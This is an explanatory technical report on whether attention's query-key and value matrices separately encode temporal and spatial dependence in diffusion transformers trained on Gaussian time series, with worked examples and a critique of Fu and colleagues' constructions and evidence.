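# Do query-key and value matrices separate time from content in transformer attention?

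## How attention divides choosing a position from copying its content

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as the words of a text, the frames of a video, or a week of instrument readings. Its characteristic operation is attention, which updates the network's representation of one position in the sequence with information from other positions. In each attention layer, query and key weights determine how much one position's representation draws on another's, and value weights determine what information is copied.

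Fu, Dou and colleagues (2024) proposed a further division of labour in *Diffusion Transformer Captures Spatial-Temporal Dependencies*. In the transformers they trained on synthetic time series, queries and keys appeared to handle time, and values appeared to handle the relations among measurements taken at the same moment. If this were true in general, researchers would know in advance which matrices to search for what a trained network has learned about change over time, and which to search for what it has learned about relations at a single moment. The idea needs a more precise statement before anyone can test it.

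### Tokens, layers and heads

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens as input. A token is a word or part of a word in a language model, and everything observed at one time step in a time-series model. The network turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. Attention alone does not account for order (shuffling the tokens shuffles the outputs in the same way), so the designer has to supply order separately, usually as a vector that encodes the token's position. In a time series, the position is the time index and this vector is the time embedding. The rest of the token's vector comes from the data and is called its content.

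Designs differ in how they combine content and position. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes an older practice of adding the position vector to the embedding at the input, and a newer one, rotary embeddings, which applies position inside attention to the query and key vectors only. Fu and colleagues describe a third design, in which each token is two vectors joined end to end, with 16 numbers for the data and 16 for the time embedding. This makes the weights easier to inspect, because each column of a weight matrix multiplies either content or time.

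The tokens pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. The feed-forward part transforms each token's vector separately. Each part adds its output to the token's vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. The attention part usually has several heads, which work in parallel with their own weights and add their outputs together.

### One head in numbers

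Write yⱼ for the vector of token j. What one head adds to token i is

outputᵢ = sum over j of aᵢⱼ V yⱼ

where V is the value matrix and the numbers aᵢⱼ come from the scores

scoreᵢⱼ = yᵢᵀ Qᵀ K yⱼ.

Q and K are the query and key matrices, and they enter only through the query-key product QᵀK. A function called softmax turns the scores into the attention pattern: it exponentiates them and divides by their total, so that the weights aᵢⱼ for a given i are positive and sum to one. (Most implementations first divide the scores by a constant. Fu and colleagues, in their proofs, mostly use a simpler function that sets negative scores to zero.)

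Take three days of temperature at one place. Each token has three numbers: the day's departure from normal, then a two-number time embedding. The embeddings lie on a circle and each day turns by the same angle, so the inner product of two of them depends only on how many days lie between. Let Q and K drop the temperature and keep the time embedding, and let V do the reverse. For Wednesday the head computes:

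| Day read | Temperature | Time embedding | Score from Wednesday | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | +2 | (1, 0) | −0.28 | 0.14 |
| Tuesday | −1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Wednesday | +1 | (−0.28, 0.96) | 1.00 | 0.51 |

The output is 0.14 × 2 + 0.34 × (−1) + 0.51 × 1, or about 0.45. Q and K determine the weights in this sum, and V determines the values they multiply. Doubling V doubles the output and leaves the weights unchanged. With V restored, flipping the sign of K changes the weights to 0.59, 0.25 and 0.16. The head then reads mostly from Monday and the output rises to about 1.1, but the three temperatures are still +2, −1 and +1.

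### The two-circuit view

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced the practice of reading these products as separate objects. Working at the AI company Anthropic on very small language models that had attention layers and no feed-forward ones, they observed that which tokens a head reads from is separable from what it moves. In an ordinary implementation the head multiplies its result by an output matrix O before adding it to the residual stream, so the thing to study on the "what" side is the value-output product OV. They named the two halves the QK circuit and the OV circuit. (In the formula above, as in the one Fu and colleagues use, a single matrix V does the work of both V and O.)

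They supported the separation with a thought experiment. If you run the model once, record every attention pattern, and run it again with those patterns frozen, the output of the second run is a linear function of the tokens, so the nonlinearity in such a model is entirely in the patterns.

The two circuits separate cleanly within a head, but Elhage and colleagues also worked out that, in deeper models, where a later head attends can depend on what an earlier head copied. This is because a second layer's queries and keys act on the residual stream, which by then contains whatever the first layer's value-output products added to it.

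This view is now standard. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, build their account of attention on it, as do Zhang and colleagues. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) starts from the same split and treats the attention pattern as the half that one can already plot and read, and the value-output side as the opaque half. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) analyzes attention at a finer level than the head. It decomposes the attention matrices of a small language model into subcomponents, and reports that some value subcomponents are not localized to particular heads and seem to carry information about both grammar and subject matter. Both kinds of information would count as content here, since both come from the data.

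None of this work assigns time specifically to queries and keys. The two-circuit view distinguishes the roles of "where to read" and "what to carry" but doesn't specify what information fills them. Fu and colleagues proposed an answer for one family of models, and to state it they needed a way to describe dependence in the data.

### Dependence across days and across stations

Daily average wind speeds at 11 weather stations in Ireland from 1961 to 1978, a data set popular with statisticians, show two kinds of dependence. A windy day at a station tends to follow another windy day, and this temporal dependence weakens as the gap between days grows. Nearby stations also tend to be windy on the same day, which is spatial dependence. Fu and colleagues use "spatial" for any dependence among the entries of the data vector at one time index. Those entries could be wind speeds at different stations,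 coordinates of a compressed video frame, or share prices.

For data with N time indices and d entries at each, an N by N matrix Γ (gamma) describes the temporal dependence and a d by d covariance matrix Σ (sigma) describes the spatial dependence. The covariance of the whole data set is separable if the covariance between entry k at time i and entry l at time j is always Γᵢⱼ × Σₖₗ. The full covariance matrix is then the Kronecker product Γ ⊗ Σ, which is formed by replacing each entry of Γ with that entry times the whole of Σ.

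Two stations and two days are enough to see it. Suppose station A has variance 4, station B has variance 9, and their covariance on the same day is 2. Suppose Γ has 1 on its diagonal and 0.5 off it. Then Γ ⊗ Σ is:

| | A, Monday | B, Monday | A, Tuesday | B, Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A, Monday** | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **B, Monday** | 2 | 9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| **A, Tuesday** | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| **B, Tuesday** | 1 | 4.5 | 2 | 9 |

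The top right block is half of Σ. Doubling Γ and halving Σ would give the same table, so the table determines the two factors only up to a constant. Fu and colleagues fix this constant by setting the diagonal entries of Γ to 1.

Separability is a strong restriction. In the table, A on Monday covaries with B on Tuesday exactly as much as B on Monday does with A on Tuesday. If weather fronts usually cross A first and reach B a day later, the two real covariances will differ, and no choice of Γ and Σ can reproduce them. People assume separability because it reduces computation. In *Validating spatial-temporal separability for stationary processes*, Bai, Dette and Yuan (2026) give the example of 500 time points and 20 locations. Without the assumption, one has to invert a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix; with it, one inverts a 500 by 500 matrix and a 20 by 20 one. They add that researchers rarely assume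 separability out of a belief that it holds exactly.

A separable covariance approximates that of the Irish wind data well, even though the data are not exactly separable. Tsiligkaridis and Hero (2013), in *Covariance Estimation in High Dimensions via Kronecker Product Expansions*, wrote the covariance of eight-day stretches as a sum of Kronecker products, which is possible for any covariance matrix, and found 94.60% of its energy (a measure based on squared size) in the first term and 1.07% in the second. Constantinou, Kokoszka and Reimherr (2015), in *Testing separability of space–time functional processes*, tested the data for exact separability and rejected it. Fu and colleagues avoided this problem in their main experiments by generating data from a Gaussian process (a random process whose values at any set of times are jointly Gaussian) with an exactly separable covariance. Their network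 therefore had a true Γ and Σ to find, whereas a network trained on real video would not.

Now multiply Γ ⊗ Σ by a long vector made of one piece sⱼ for each time index. Piece i of the result is

sum over j of Γᵢⱼ Σ sⱼ.

This has the same form as a head's output, with Γᵢⱼ in place of the attention weight aᵢⱼ and Σ in place of V. The proposal starts from this resemblance, and Fu and colleagues built a theoretical network around it.

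### Diffusion models and the score function

The networks in question are diffusion transformers. A diffusion model generates data by removing noise a little at a time. Training relies on a forward process that gradually drowns clean data in Gaussian noise: at diffusion step t, a clean sequence x₀ has become αₜx₀ plus σₜ times random noise, where αₜ = exp(−t/2) shrinks towards zero and σₜ = √(1 − exp(−t)) grows towards one. To generate something new, the model starts from pure noise and runs the process backwards, and for that it needs the score function. This is the gradient of the logarithm of the noisy data's probability density, in other words the direction in which a small change to the data raises its log-probability fastest. For a single Gaussian number x with mean m and variance s², the score is −(x − m)/s², a pull towards the mean that is stronger when the distribution is narrower.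 For real data nobody has a formula for the score, so a neural network learns to estimate it, and when that network is a transformer the result is a diffusion transformer. For the Gaussian data of Fu and colleagues, with mean μ, there is a formula:

score at step t = −(αₜ² Γ ⊗ Σ + σₜ² I)⁻¹ (x − αₜμ)

where I is the identity matrix. A network that estimates this score well has to take account of both Γ and Σ somewhere in its weights.

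The diffusion step t is easy to confuse with the time index, which identifies the day. The diffusion step gives the noise level, which is the same for all days, so in a week of wind data at a late diffusion step, all seven days are equally noisy. The forward process adds noise to each day independently, but the backward process cannot treat the days separately because the score for Wednesday depends on the noisy values for Tuesday and the other days.

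### The claim

Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer diffusion transformer on sequences of 128 time steps, each with 8 entries. From heat maps of its weights, they concluded that the attention scores, which the query-key product determines, capture Γ, and that the value matrix determines Σ.

Splitting each token into content x and time embedding e makes it possible to write down what this involves. The score between tokens i and j becomes a sum of four terms, one for each pairing: content with content, content with time, time with content, and time with time. The vector that the value matrix produces from token j becomes a sum of two terms, one from xⱼ and one from eⱼ. The claim then has three parts:

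1. The query-key product works on time, so the time-with-time term outweighs the other three.
2. The value matrix works on content, so the term from xⱼ outweighs the term from eⱼ.
3. The same split recurs in layer after layer.

Saying that a matrix "works on" time or content could mean only that its large weights are in the columns that multiply time or content. Fu and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the query-key matrix represents Γ and the value matrix represents Σ. This does not follow from the weaker claim. A query-key product could put all its weight on the time embeddings and still produce a pattern quite unlike Γ. A value matrix that copied the data unchanged would work on content but hold no information about Σ.

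The architecture does not guarantee even the weaker version. In the example with three days of temperatures, we can keep V as it was and choose Q and K so that they keep the temperature and drop the time embedding. Wednesday's scores are then 2, −1 and 1, the products of its own temperature with each day's, and the weights are 0.71, 0.04 and 0.26. The head reads mostly from Monday because Monday was warm too, and the order of the days has no effect. We could equally choose a V that keeps the time embeddings and drops the temperatures.

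Trained networks use queries and keys to match content as well as position. In the one-layer language models that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, most heads devoted much of their capacity to copying tokens, and their queries and keys matched tokens by content. Only a few heads were primarily positional. Rotary embeddings bring the design somewhat closer to separating time from content, since they apply position to queries and keys but not to values. However, those queries and keys still receive content and can match on it.

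So if the split appears in a trained network, the explanation has to include the data and the training. For Gaussian data, an obvious candidate is that the score formula multiplies the noisy data by a matrix that does not depend on the data. The weight Monday's weather should get in computing Wednesday's score therefore depends only on the noise level and the two dates, not on the weather on either day. A head could learn to ignore content when choosing where to read without performing any worse. In text, by contrast, which earlier word matters often depends on what the words are.

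## A constructed network in which queries and keys handle time and values handle space

For Gaussian data, the score at each diffusion step is a fixed matrix times the noisy data's deviation from its mean. Fu and colleagues constructed transformer weights by hand that perform this multiplication to any desired accuracy. In their network, the queries and keys use only time embeddings, while the value matrices hold multiples of Σ. They later used this design to interpret the weights of trained networks. However, the location of the temporal matrix Γ in the network depends on the attention's activation function, which complicates the claim that query-key and value matrices separate time from content.

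### Replacing an inverse with repeated steps

The score formula follows from the forward process. Since the noisy sequence x is αₜ times the clean one plus independent noise of variance σₜ², it is Gaussian with mean αₜμ and covariance

C = αₜ² Γ ⊗ Σ + σₜ² I.

Up to a constant, the log-density of this Gaussian is −½ bᵀC⁻¹b, where b = x − αₜμ is the deviation from the mean. Its gradient with respect to x, called the score, is −C⁻¹b.

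The difficulty is the inverse. For 128 time steps with 8 entries each, C has 1,024 rows and columns, and C⁻¹ doesn't have the form Γ ⊗ Σ or any other single Kronecker product. Fu and colleagues get round it by treating the score as the solution of a minimization problem. Consider the function

L(s) = ½ sᵀC s + bᵀs.

Its gradient is C s + b, which vanishes only at s = −C⁻¹b. As long as there is some noise, C is positive definite, so L is shaped like a bowl and this point is its minimum. Gradient descent finds the minimum by starting from s = 0 and repeating

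s ← s − η (C s + b)

with a suitable step size η. Each repetition multiplies by C and never has to invert it. If C and b were the single numbers 2 and 1, the score would be −0.5, and steps with η = 0.4 would run 0, −0.4, −0.48, −0.496.

The number of steps depends on the condition number κ of C, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. With the best fixed step size, each step multiplies the remaining error by at most (κ − 1)/(κ + 1). Fu and colleagues use a technique called algorithm unrolling, which gives each step its own group of layers, also called blocks, so that one pass through the network carries out the whole loop.

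### The part of each step that has the form of attention

Token i stores its own piece sᵢ of the current estimate. For that piece, one step of gradient descent is

sᵢ ← sᵢ − η [ αₜ² (sum over j of Γᵢⱼ Σ sⱼ) + σₜ² sᵢ + (xᵢ − αₜμᵢ) ].

The last two terms in the square brackets involve only token i, so a feed-forward layer can compute them. The first term depends on the other tokens, and it contains the sum that the previous section matched to an attention head's output, with Γᵢⱼ as the attention weight and Σ as the value matrix.

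Take three days and two stations. Let Γ have rows (1, 0.5, 0.25), (0.5, 1, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.5, 1), let Σ have rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and let the current estimates be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Tuesday's sum is then:

| Day read | Estimate sⱼ | Σ sⱼ | Weight Γ for Tuesday | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | 0.5 | (1, 0.5) |
| Tuesday | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) |
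| Wednesday | (1, 1) | (3, 2) | 0.5 | (1.5, 1) |

Tuesday receives (3.5, 2.5). Weighting the same three vectors Σ sⱼ by the other rows of Γ gives (3.25, 2) for Monday and (4, 2.75) for Wednesday. If the days were independent, Γ would be the identity matrix and each day would receive only its own Σ sᵢ.

The values here carry the running estimate of the score rather than the raw data. The estimate still counts as content because the network computes it from the data. At the first step s is zero, so attention contributes nothing and sᵢ becomes −η(xᵢ − αₜμᵢ), which is the recentred data multiplied by −η. Attention begins to contribute at the second step.

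The example also shows roughly how deep such a network has to be. When the signal and the noise have equal weight (αₜ² = σₜ² = 0.5), C has a condition number of about 5, and 12 steps are enough to guarantee an error below 1% of its starting value. When the noise variance falls to 0.01, the condition number rises to about 29, and 68 steps are needed for the same guarantee. More steps are therefore needed in the last stage of generation, when noise is low and the fine detail appears.

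### ReLU attention: four heads for every lag

Fu and colleagues first build the sum with ReLU, the simpler function that only sets negative scores to zero, so the attention weights need not sum to one.

Each token is a vector with separate slots for the data xᵢ, the time embedding eᵢ, numbers that depend on the diffusion step, the estimate sᵢ, the mean, the constant 1, and working space. The query-key product is a diagonal matrix with ones in the slots for the time embedding, an adjustable number in the slot for the constant, and zeros elsewhere. The score between tokens i and j is therefore eᵢ·eⱼ plus a constant, and the data cannot affect it.

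That is enough to identify the lag, meaning the number of time steps between two tokens. The construction assumes that all time embeddings have the same length r and that the distance between two of them grows with the lag. Since

eᵢ·eⱼ = r² − ½ ‖eᵢ − eⱼ‖²,

each lag produces its own value of the inner product. With the three time embeddings of the previous section's temperature example, it is 1 for a day with itself, 0.6 for neighbouring days and −0.28 for days two apart.

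A head that should respond only to neighbouring days needs a weight of one at 0.6 and zero at the other two values. One ReLU can't do this, because it keeps rising once it has started. Four of them can form a bump with a flat top:

| Head | Constant added to the score | Weight at lag 0 | Weight at lag 1 | Weight at lag 2 | Sign of the value matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | + |
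| Second | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | − |
| Third | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | − |
| Fourth | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | + |
| Signed total | | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | |

Multiplying the total by 10 gives the desired 0, 1, 0. Four more heads with different constants detect lag 0, and another four detect lag 2. In general the construction uses 4J heads, where J is the number of lags it keeps.

The heads can now pick out neighbouring days, but they don't yet encode how strongly those days correlate. Fu and colleagues put that correlation, γₘ for lag m, in the value matrix. For lag 1 in the example, γ₁ is 0.5, so the four value matrices are ±10 × 0.5 × Σ, or ±5Σ. They are ±10Σ for lag 0 and ±2.5Σ for lag 2.

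Σ can be recovered, up to scale, from any one of the twelve value matrices, and all of Γ can then be recovered from their relative sizes. The twelve query-key products differ from one another only in a threshold, and they would be exactly the same for persistent weather and for weather that hardly persisted at all. (Since ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z) for positive c, one could move a positive γₘ into the query-key product as an overall scale, but it would still be a separate number for each head and not part of the pattern's shape.) So this network satisfies the weaker claim, that the query-key product works on time and the value matrix on content, but not the stronger claim that the query-key product represents Γ.

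Fu and colleagues describe the attention layer as computing eᵢ·eⱼ to approximate the correlation between two times. Both the inner product and the correlation fall as the lag grows, so their matrices look alike, but they are different. In the example, the inner products are 1, 0.6 and −0.28, and the correlations are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Here the lag detectors and the numbers γₘ together produce the correlation.

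The rest of the gradient step takes several more blocks, none of which mixes tokens. The second block adds the terms σₜ² sᵢ and xᵢ − αₜμᵢ with its feed-forward layer, and its query, key and value matrices are all zero. Further blocks multiply quantities that both vary, such as αₜ² and sᵢ, which a single linear layer can't do. The division between time and space therefore recurs only once per gradient step.

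Even if each multiplication took only one block, a 12-layer network like the one Fu and colleagues trained could fit at most four steps. In the three-day example with equal signal and noise, four steps guarantee only that the error falls to about 20% of its starting value. If a trained network of that depth estimates the score accurately, it must be using a method that needs fewer layers for the same accuracy.

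### Softmax attention: one head for the whole kernel

The second construction uses softmax, as ordinary transformers do, and it comes much closer to the strong claim. It requires the temporal correlation to follow a Gaussian kernel,

Γᵢⱼ = exp(−‖eᵢ − eⱼ‖² / ℓ),

where the bandwidth ℓ sets how slowly the correlation fades. Expanding the squared distance gives

Γᵢⱼ = exp((2 eᵢ·eⱼ − 2r²) / ℓ).

Softmax exponentiates its scores, so a single head with score 2 eᵢ·eⱼ / ℓ produces this kernel for all lags at once. The constant −2r²/ℓ cancels when softmax normalizes the scores. The value matrix contains Σ but not γₘ.

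(The formula as printed in the appendix by Fu and colleagues has the exponent's sign reversed, and so does the query-key product that goes with it. Taken literally, correlation would grow with distance: with the three-day embeddings and ℓ = 2, Monday and Wednesday would have a correlation of 3.6. Changing the sign of the query-key product repairs the construction, and the rest of the argument goes through.)

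The head in the previous section's temperature example was already of this kind, with ℓ = 2, but its weights don't yet match the kernel. The kernel correlates neighbouring days at 0.67 and days two apart at 0.28, so Wednesday's weights on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday should be 0.28, 0.67 and 1. Softmax makes each row sum to one, so it returns 0.14, 0.34 and 0.51, which are in the right proportions but too small by a factor of 1.95. For Tuesday, which has a neighbour on both sides, the factor is 2.34. The attention pattern is therefore Γ with each row divided by its sum, and unlike Γ it isn't symmetric.

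To undo the division, Fu and colleagues add the plain time index i to the token. A feed-forward layer computes the row total from this index, and a multiplication module multiplies the head's output by that total. The totals depend only on position, so the network can compute them once and reuse them at every step. But the feed-forward weights that compute them contain the correlations at each lag, so some temporal information is stored outside attention. In a long sequence, the correction matters mostly near the ends, because the totals are nearly equal for all other tokens and the value matrix could absorb a common factor.

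The two constructions perform the same gradient step and store Γ in different places:

| | ReLU attention | Softmax attention |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in the layer that mixes tokens | 4J | 1 |
| Query-key product | Compares time embeddings against a threshold | Compares time embeddings, scaled by 2/ℓ |
| Value matrix | γₘΣ times a constant, with either sign | Σ |
| Location of the numbers in Γ | Value matrices | Query-key product, and the feed-forward layer that restores the row totals |
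| Temporal correlations it can express | Any that depend only on the lag | Gaussian kernel |

The softmax version is simple because, as in the last row, the correlation is a Gaussian kernel, which is exactly what softmax yields when it exponentiates an inner product of time embeddings. If the correlation fell as exp(−‖eᵢ − eⱼ‖/ℓ), without the square, the required score would no longer be a constant plus a multiple of that inner product. If days two apart were negatively correlated, one softmax head couldn't produce the required weights with any embedding, because its weights are always positive. A second head with the value matrix −Σ would have to supply the negative part.

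### What the approximation theorem guarantees

The main theorem of Fu and colleagues on this point, their Theorem 1, turns the ReLU construction into a statement about size. Fix an error level ε and a smallest amount of noise. The theorem states that a transformer exists whose expected squared error in the score is at most ε/σₜ² at every diffusion step with at least that much noise. It bounds the transformer's dimensions as follows:

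- The width of each token grows in proportion to the number of data entries plus the length of the time embedding. It doesn't depend on the length of the sequence.
- The number of blocks grows in proportion to the condition number at the smallest noise level, times the square of a logarithm that involves the sequence length, the number of entries and the error.
- The number of heads grows with the bandwidth ℓ times a similar logarithm. When correlation follows a Gaussian kernel, it grows only with the square root of that product.
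- The size of the weights grows roughly in proportion to the total number of data values in a sequence, and in inverse proportion to the smallest noise variance.

A network that treated the whole sequence as one long vector would have to be wider for longer sequences. The constructed network can be smaller because all pairs of tokens share one value matrix and one rule about lags. The reduction in size is largest when correlations decay quickly, since the condition number then stays moderate and few lags need heads. The softmax version needs only one head, but the bound on the size of its weights grows with the square of the sequence length.

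The theorem directly covers only time series whose neighbouring steps are weakly correlated. The ReLU network leaves out correlations beyond J lags, which can leave a matrix that isn't a valid covariance. For example, if neighbouring days correlate at 0.9 and days two apart at 0.81, setting the 0.81 to zero gives a matrix with an eigenvalue of about −0.27. With little noise, L(s) may then have no minimum for gradient descent to find. To exclude such cases, the theorem requires the bandwidth to be small compared with the spacing of the time embeddings, which limits the correlation between neighbouring steps to exp(−1), or about 0.37. Neighbouring steps correlate at more than 0.7 in all of Fu and colleagues' experiments, so the theorem doesn't directly cover them.

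They call the requirement a technical convenience, and their argument works whenever the truncated matrix has no negative eigenvalues. The softmax version truncates nothing, so it avoids the problem for Gaussian kernels. Still, the theorem as stated covers data with much shorter memory than the data they trained on.

Theorem 1 also establishes only that suitable weights exist, not whether training would find them. A second theorem of Fu and colleagues bounds how much data the model needs, but it assumes that training reaches the lowest possible loss within the class of networks, and the network with the lowest loss need not resemble the constructed one. Separate, newer work proves results about the training process itself. *Transformers Learn the Optimal DDPM Denoiser for Multi-Token GMMs* (2026) presents what is, to its authors' knowledge, the first proof of convergence for training transformer-based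 diffusion models, on data drawn from a mixture of Gaussians.

### When one head is enough

Both constructions rely on the covariance of the clean data being exactly separable. Fu and colleagues don't examine to what extent queries and keys still handle time and values still handle space without that assumption. The derivation below is original to this report and needs only linear algebra.

Take a head whose pattern depends on positions alone, so that its matrix of attention weights A is the same for every input, and let W be its value-output product. When the tokens hold vectors zⱼ, the head adds

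sum over j of Aᵢⱼ W zⱼ

to token i. For the whole sequence, this is the matrix A ⊗ W acting on the stacked vector z. Heads in the same layer add their outputs, so H such heads compute

A₁ ⊗ W₁ + A₂ ⊗ W₂ + … + A_H ⊗ W_H.

Suppose the layer has to apply a linear map M to the whole sequence. We can divide M into d × d blocks, where block Mᵢⱼ turns token j's vector into its contribution to token i. One head can only produce blocks of the form AᵢⱼW, which are all multiples of the same matrix W. With H heads, every block is a linear combination of W₁ to W_H. The minimum number of heads is therefore the largest number of linearly independent blocks in M. One head is enough exactly when M is separable.

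This count assumes that a head can produce any attention pattern. Softmax heads can't, because their weights are positive and each row has a fixed total, so they may need additional heads or rescaling, as described above. The count also doesn't cover heads whose patterns depend on content, since those don't compute a linear map.

A simple autoregression, in which each day's value is a fraction of the previous day's plus fresh noise, is already outside the separable case. Consider two independent measurements, each with variance 1. The first keeps 0.9 of its value from one day to the next, and the second keeps 0.1. Their covariance blocks are all diagonal:

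| Days apart | First measurement | Second measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.01 |

The row for one day apart isn't a multiple of the row for the same day, so multiplying by this covariance takes two heads. The first head's attention pattern fades slowly, as powers of 0.9, and its value matrix keeps only the first measurement. The second head's pattern fades quickly, as powers of 0.1, and its value matrix keeps only the second measurement.

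In this pair of heads, the query-key products still handle time and the value matrices still select among the data entries. But the covariance of the data on a single day is the identity matrix, which neither value matrix equals, and there is no single Γ for a query-key product to represent. To find out that the first measurement is the persistent one, you need to know which query-key product goes with which value matrix. You would miss this if you inspected all the query-key products together and then all the value matrices together.

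A network restricted to one head could only approximate this covariance. Over three days, the best single Kronecker product accounts for 88% of it, by the same squared-size measure that gave 94.60% for the Irish wind data. That product gives both measurements a correlation of about 0.62 between neighbouring days, which is far from the true value for either.

Noise causes a similar problem even when the clean data are perfectly separable. The inverse C⁻¹ weights the days differently along different spatial directions, because the same amount of noise matters more in a direction where the signal is weak. For example, suppose two days have a correlation of 0.5, Σ is the matrix from the three-day example, and signal and noise are equal. The other day's weight in the score is then −0.36 times the day's own weight along the direction in which Σ has its largest variance and −0.14 times along the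 direction with the smallest, and one pattern can't provide both ratios.

A layer that computed the score in a single pass would therefore need two heads in this example. In general, it needs as many heads as Σ or Γ has distinct eigenvalues, whichever is fewer. Each head would have a value matrix that picks out one spatial direction and its own temporal pattern, which would change with the noise level. Fu and colleagues can use Σ itself as the value matrix because their network applies Γ ⊗ Σ many times and handles the noise term in the feed-forward layers, rather than applying C⁻¹ directly. For their data, with 8 entries per time step, 8 heads that ignored content could in principle compute the same score in one layer at a given noise level, but none of them would have Σ as its value matrix.

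The strong version of the claim can also fail with a single head. Suppose the task in the autoregressive example is to forecast tomorrow's values from the days so far. The best forecast multiplies today's first measurement by 0.9 and today's second by 0.1, so one head can produce it by reading only from the latest day. Its queries and keys use only time, and its value matrix has 0.9 and 0.1 on the diagonal. Those two numbers are how strongly each measurement depends on its value the day before, so the value matrix contains temporal dependence.

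## What the trained diffusion transformer's weights show, layer by layer

Fu and colleagues trained diffusion transformers on data with known Γ and Σ to see whether training produces anything like the constructed network, then plotted the weights and attention scores of all 12 layers. The plots give fair support to the weaker claim: across the layers, the largest query-key weights multiply time embeddings and the largest value weights multiply content. They give much less support to the stronger claim that the query-key product represents Γ and the value matrix represents Σ, partly because a network whose attention ignored the time index could have produced similar score maps.

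### The data and the network

Fu and colleagues used sequences of 128 time steps with 8 entries each. They set the mean to zero and drew Σ at random, as AᵀA for a matrix A of Gaussian random numbers. The correlation between two steps h apart falls as exp(−h^ν/ℓ), where ν sets the shape of the decay (ν = 2 gives the Gaussian kernel of the softmax construction) and ℓ sets how far the correlation reaches. They varied ν from 1 to 2 with ℓ at 64, and ℓ from 4 to 1,024 with ν at 2. The training sets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 sequences.

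The network adapts DiT, a diffusion transformer that Peebles and Xie designed for images. DiT cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. Here each time step is a patch, and a learned linear map turns its 8 entries into 16 content numbers, which are concatenated with the 16 numbers of the time embedding. A layer's query-key product is therefore a 32 by 32 matrix with four 16 by 16 blocks. The top left block pairs content with content, the bottom right pairs time with time, and the other two pair content with time.

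### Did the network learn the dependencies at all?

Γ and Σ can only be found inside a network that has learned them, so Fu and colleagues checked whether the network had. They generated new sequences, computed the 8 by 8 covariance matrix between two time steps, and found the multiple of the true Σ that fits it best. That multiple estimates the corresponding entry of Γ. In one comparison, they trained a 12-block transformer and a U-Net (a convolutional network, the older standard for diffusion models) of about the same size, each on 10,000 sequences for 400 epochs, or passes through the data.

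| Time steps compared | True value | Transformer | U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 11 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.011 |
| 20 and 30 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.0034 |
| 30 and 50 | 0.044 | 0.071 | −0.00038 |

(The stated setting was ν = 2 and ℓ = 64, but the true values fit exp(−h²/128), so the code that generated the data apparently had an extra factor of 2.)

The transformer comes close to the correct correlations between steps, although it makes distant steps somewhat too similar. The U-Net does much worse, and its correlation between neighbouring steps is off by a factor of 90. Fu and colleagues suspect that the limited size of its convolution filters is the cause, but that can hardly be the whole explanation, because almost any filter covers neighbouring steps.

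In other runs, the transformer's error was smaller when correlations faded faster, and it rose only mildly as the sequences grew from 16 to 256 steps. So the trained transformer holds information about both kinds of dependence. Fu and colleagues examined the weights to find which matrices hold it, since good samples alone don't show this.

### The heat maps of the weights

Fu and colleagues plot the whole query-key product for the fifth transformer block on a colour scale from 0 to 1.4. The time-with-time part is clearly the brightest of the product's four parts. Their appendix has the same plot for all 12 layers, and they say the emphasis on time holds across them. The appendix also plots each layer's value matrix, which emphasises the content coordinates instead.

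The proposal is based on the observation that the query-key and value matrices have opposite preferences. The architecture doesn't force either preference, so training must have produced them.

The evidence is visual, though. Fu and colleagues don't report the blocks' relative sizes, such as the time-with-time block's share of the squared weights, and they don't remove a block to see how the output changes. The colour scale starts at zero, so the plot presumably shows magnitudes, which would hide whether the entries in a pale block reinforce each other or cancel. They also show only one matrix per layer. If a layer has several heads, multiplying its full query and key matrices gives the sum of each head's product, and a head that matches content could be hard to see in that sum.

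### The same split within layers, not a split between them

Fu and colleagues describe a split inside each layer, between its query-key product and its value matrix, and the same split appears again in the next layer. They do not report a division of labour across layers in which some handle time and others handle space.

The layers differ in their attention scores. Fu and colleagues plotted the 128 by 128 matrix of scores for each layer at seven diffusion steps. The matrices for layers 1 and 2 have little clear structure. Those for layers 3 to 12 resemble Γ, with a bright diagonal that fades on both sides. The resemblance grows as generation proceeds and the noise falls. Fu and colleagues interpret the first two layers as still transforming their inputs and don't call them spatial layers.

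Those two layers are a problem for the stronger claim. The first layer is the only one whose input tokens are known exactly, because no earlier layer has changed them. If its query-key weights favour time, as the description of the appendix plots implies, and its scores still don't look like Γ, then a query-key product can work mainly on time embeddings without representing the temporal correlation. From layer 3 on, the scores do look like Γ, but the contents of the tokens are less certain.

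This does not quite match the construction either, because only one block in each of the construction's gradient steps mixes tokens. A trained network with Γ-like scores in ten consecutive layers must be organized differently.

The effect of depth supports the same conclusion. Fu and colleagues trained networks with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 blocks on the data with ℓ = 64 and found that 8 blocks were enough and more gave little gain. They take this as rough confirmation of their construction, but a short calculation not in their paper suggests otherwise. For this kernel, the largest eigenvalue of Γ is about 20 and the smallest is close to zero. With equal signal and noise, and Σ equal to the identity matrix, the condition number of C is about 21. Gradient descent with a fixed step size then needs nearly 50 steps to guarantee an error below 1% of its starting value, and more if Σ has the same average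 variance but unequal eigenvalues. Eight blocks, each taking a full step, would guarantee only that the error fell to a little under half its starting value. The trained network therefore needs fewer layers than gradient descent would. It may still separate time from content in the same way, but the construction would not explain why.

### From large weights to large scores

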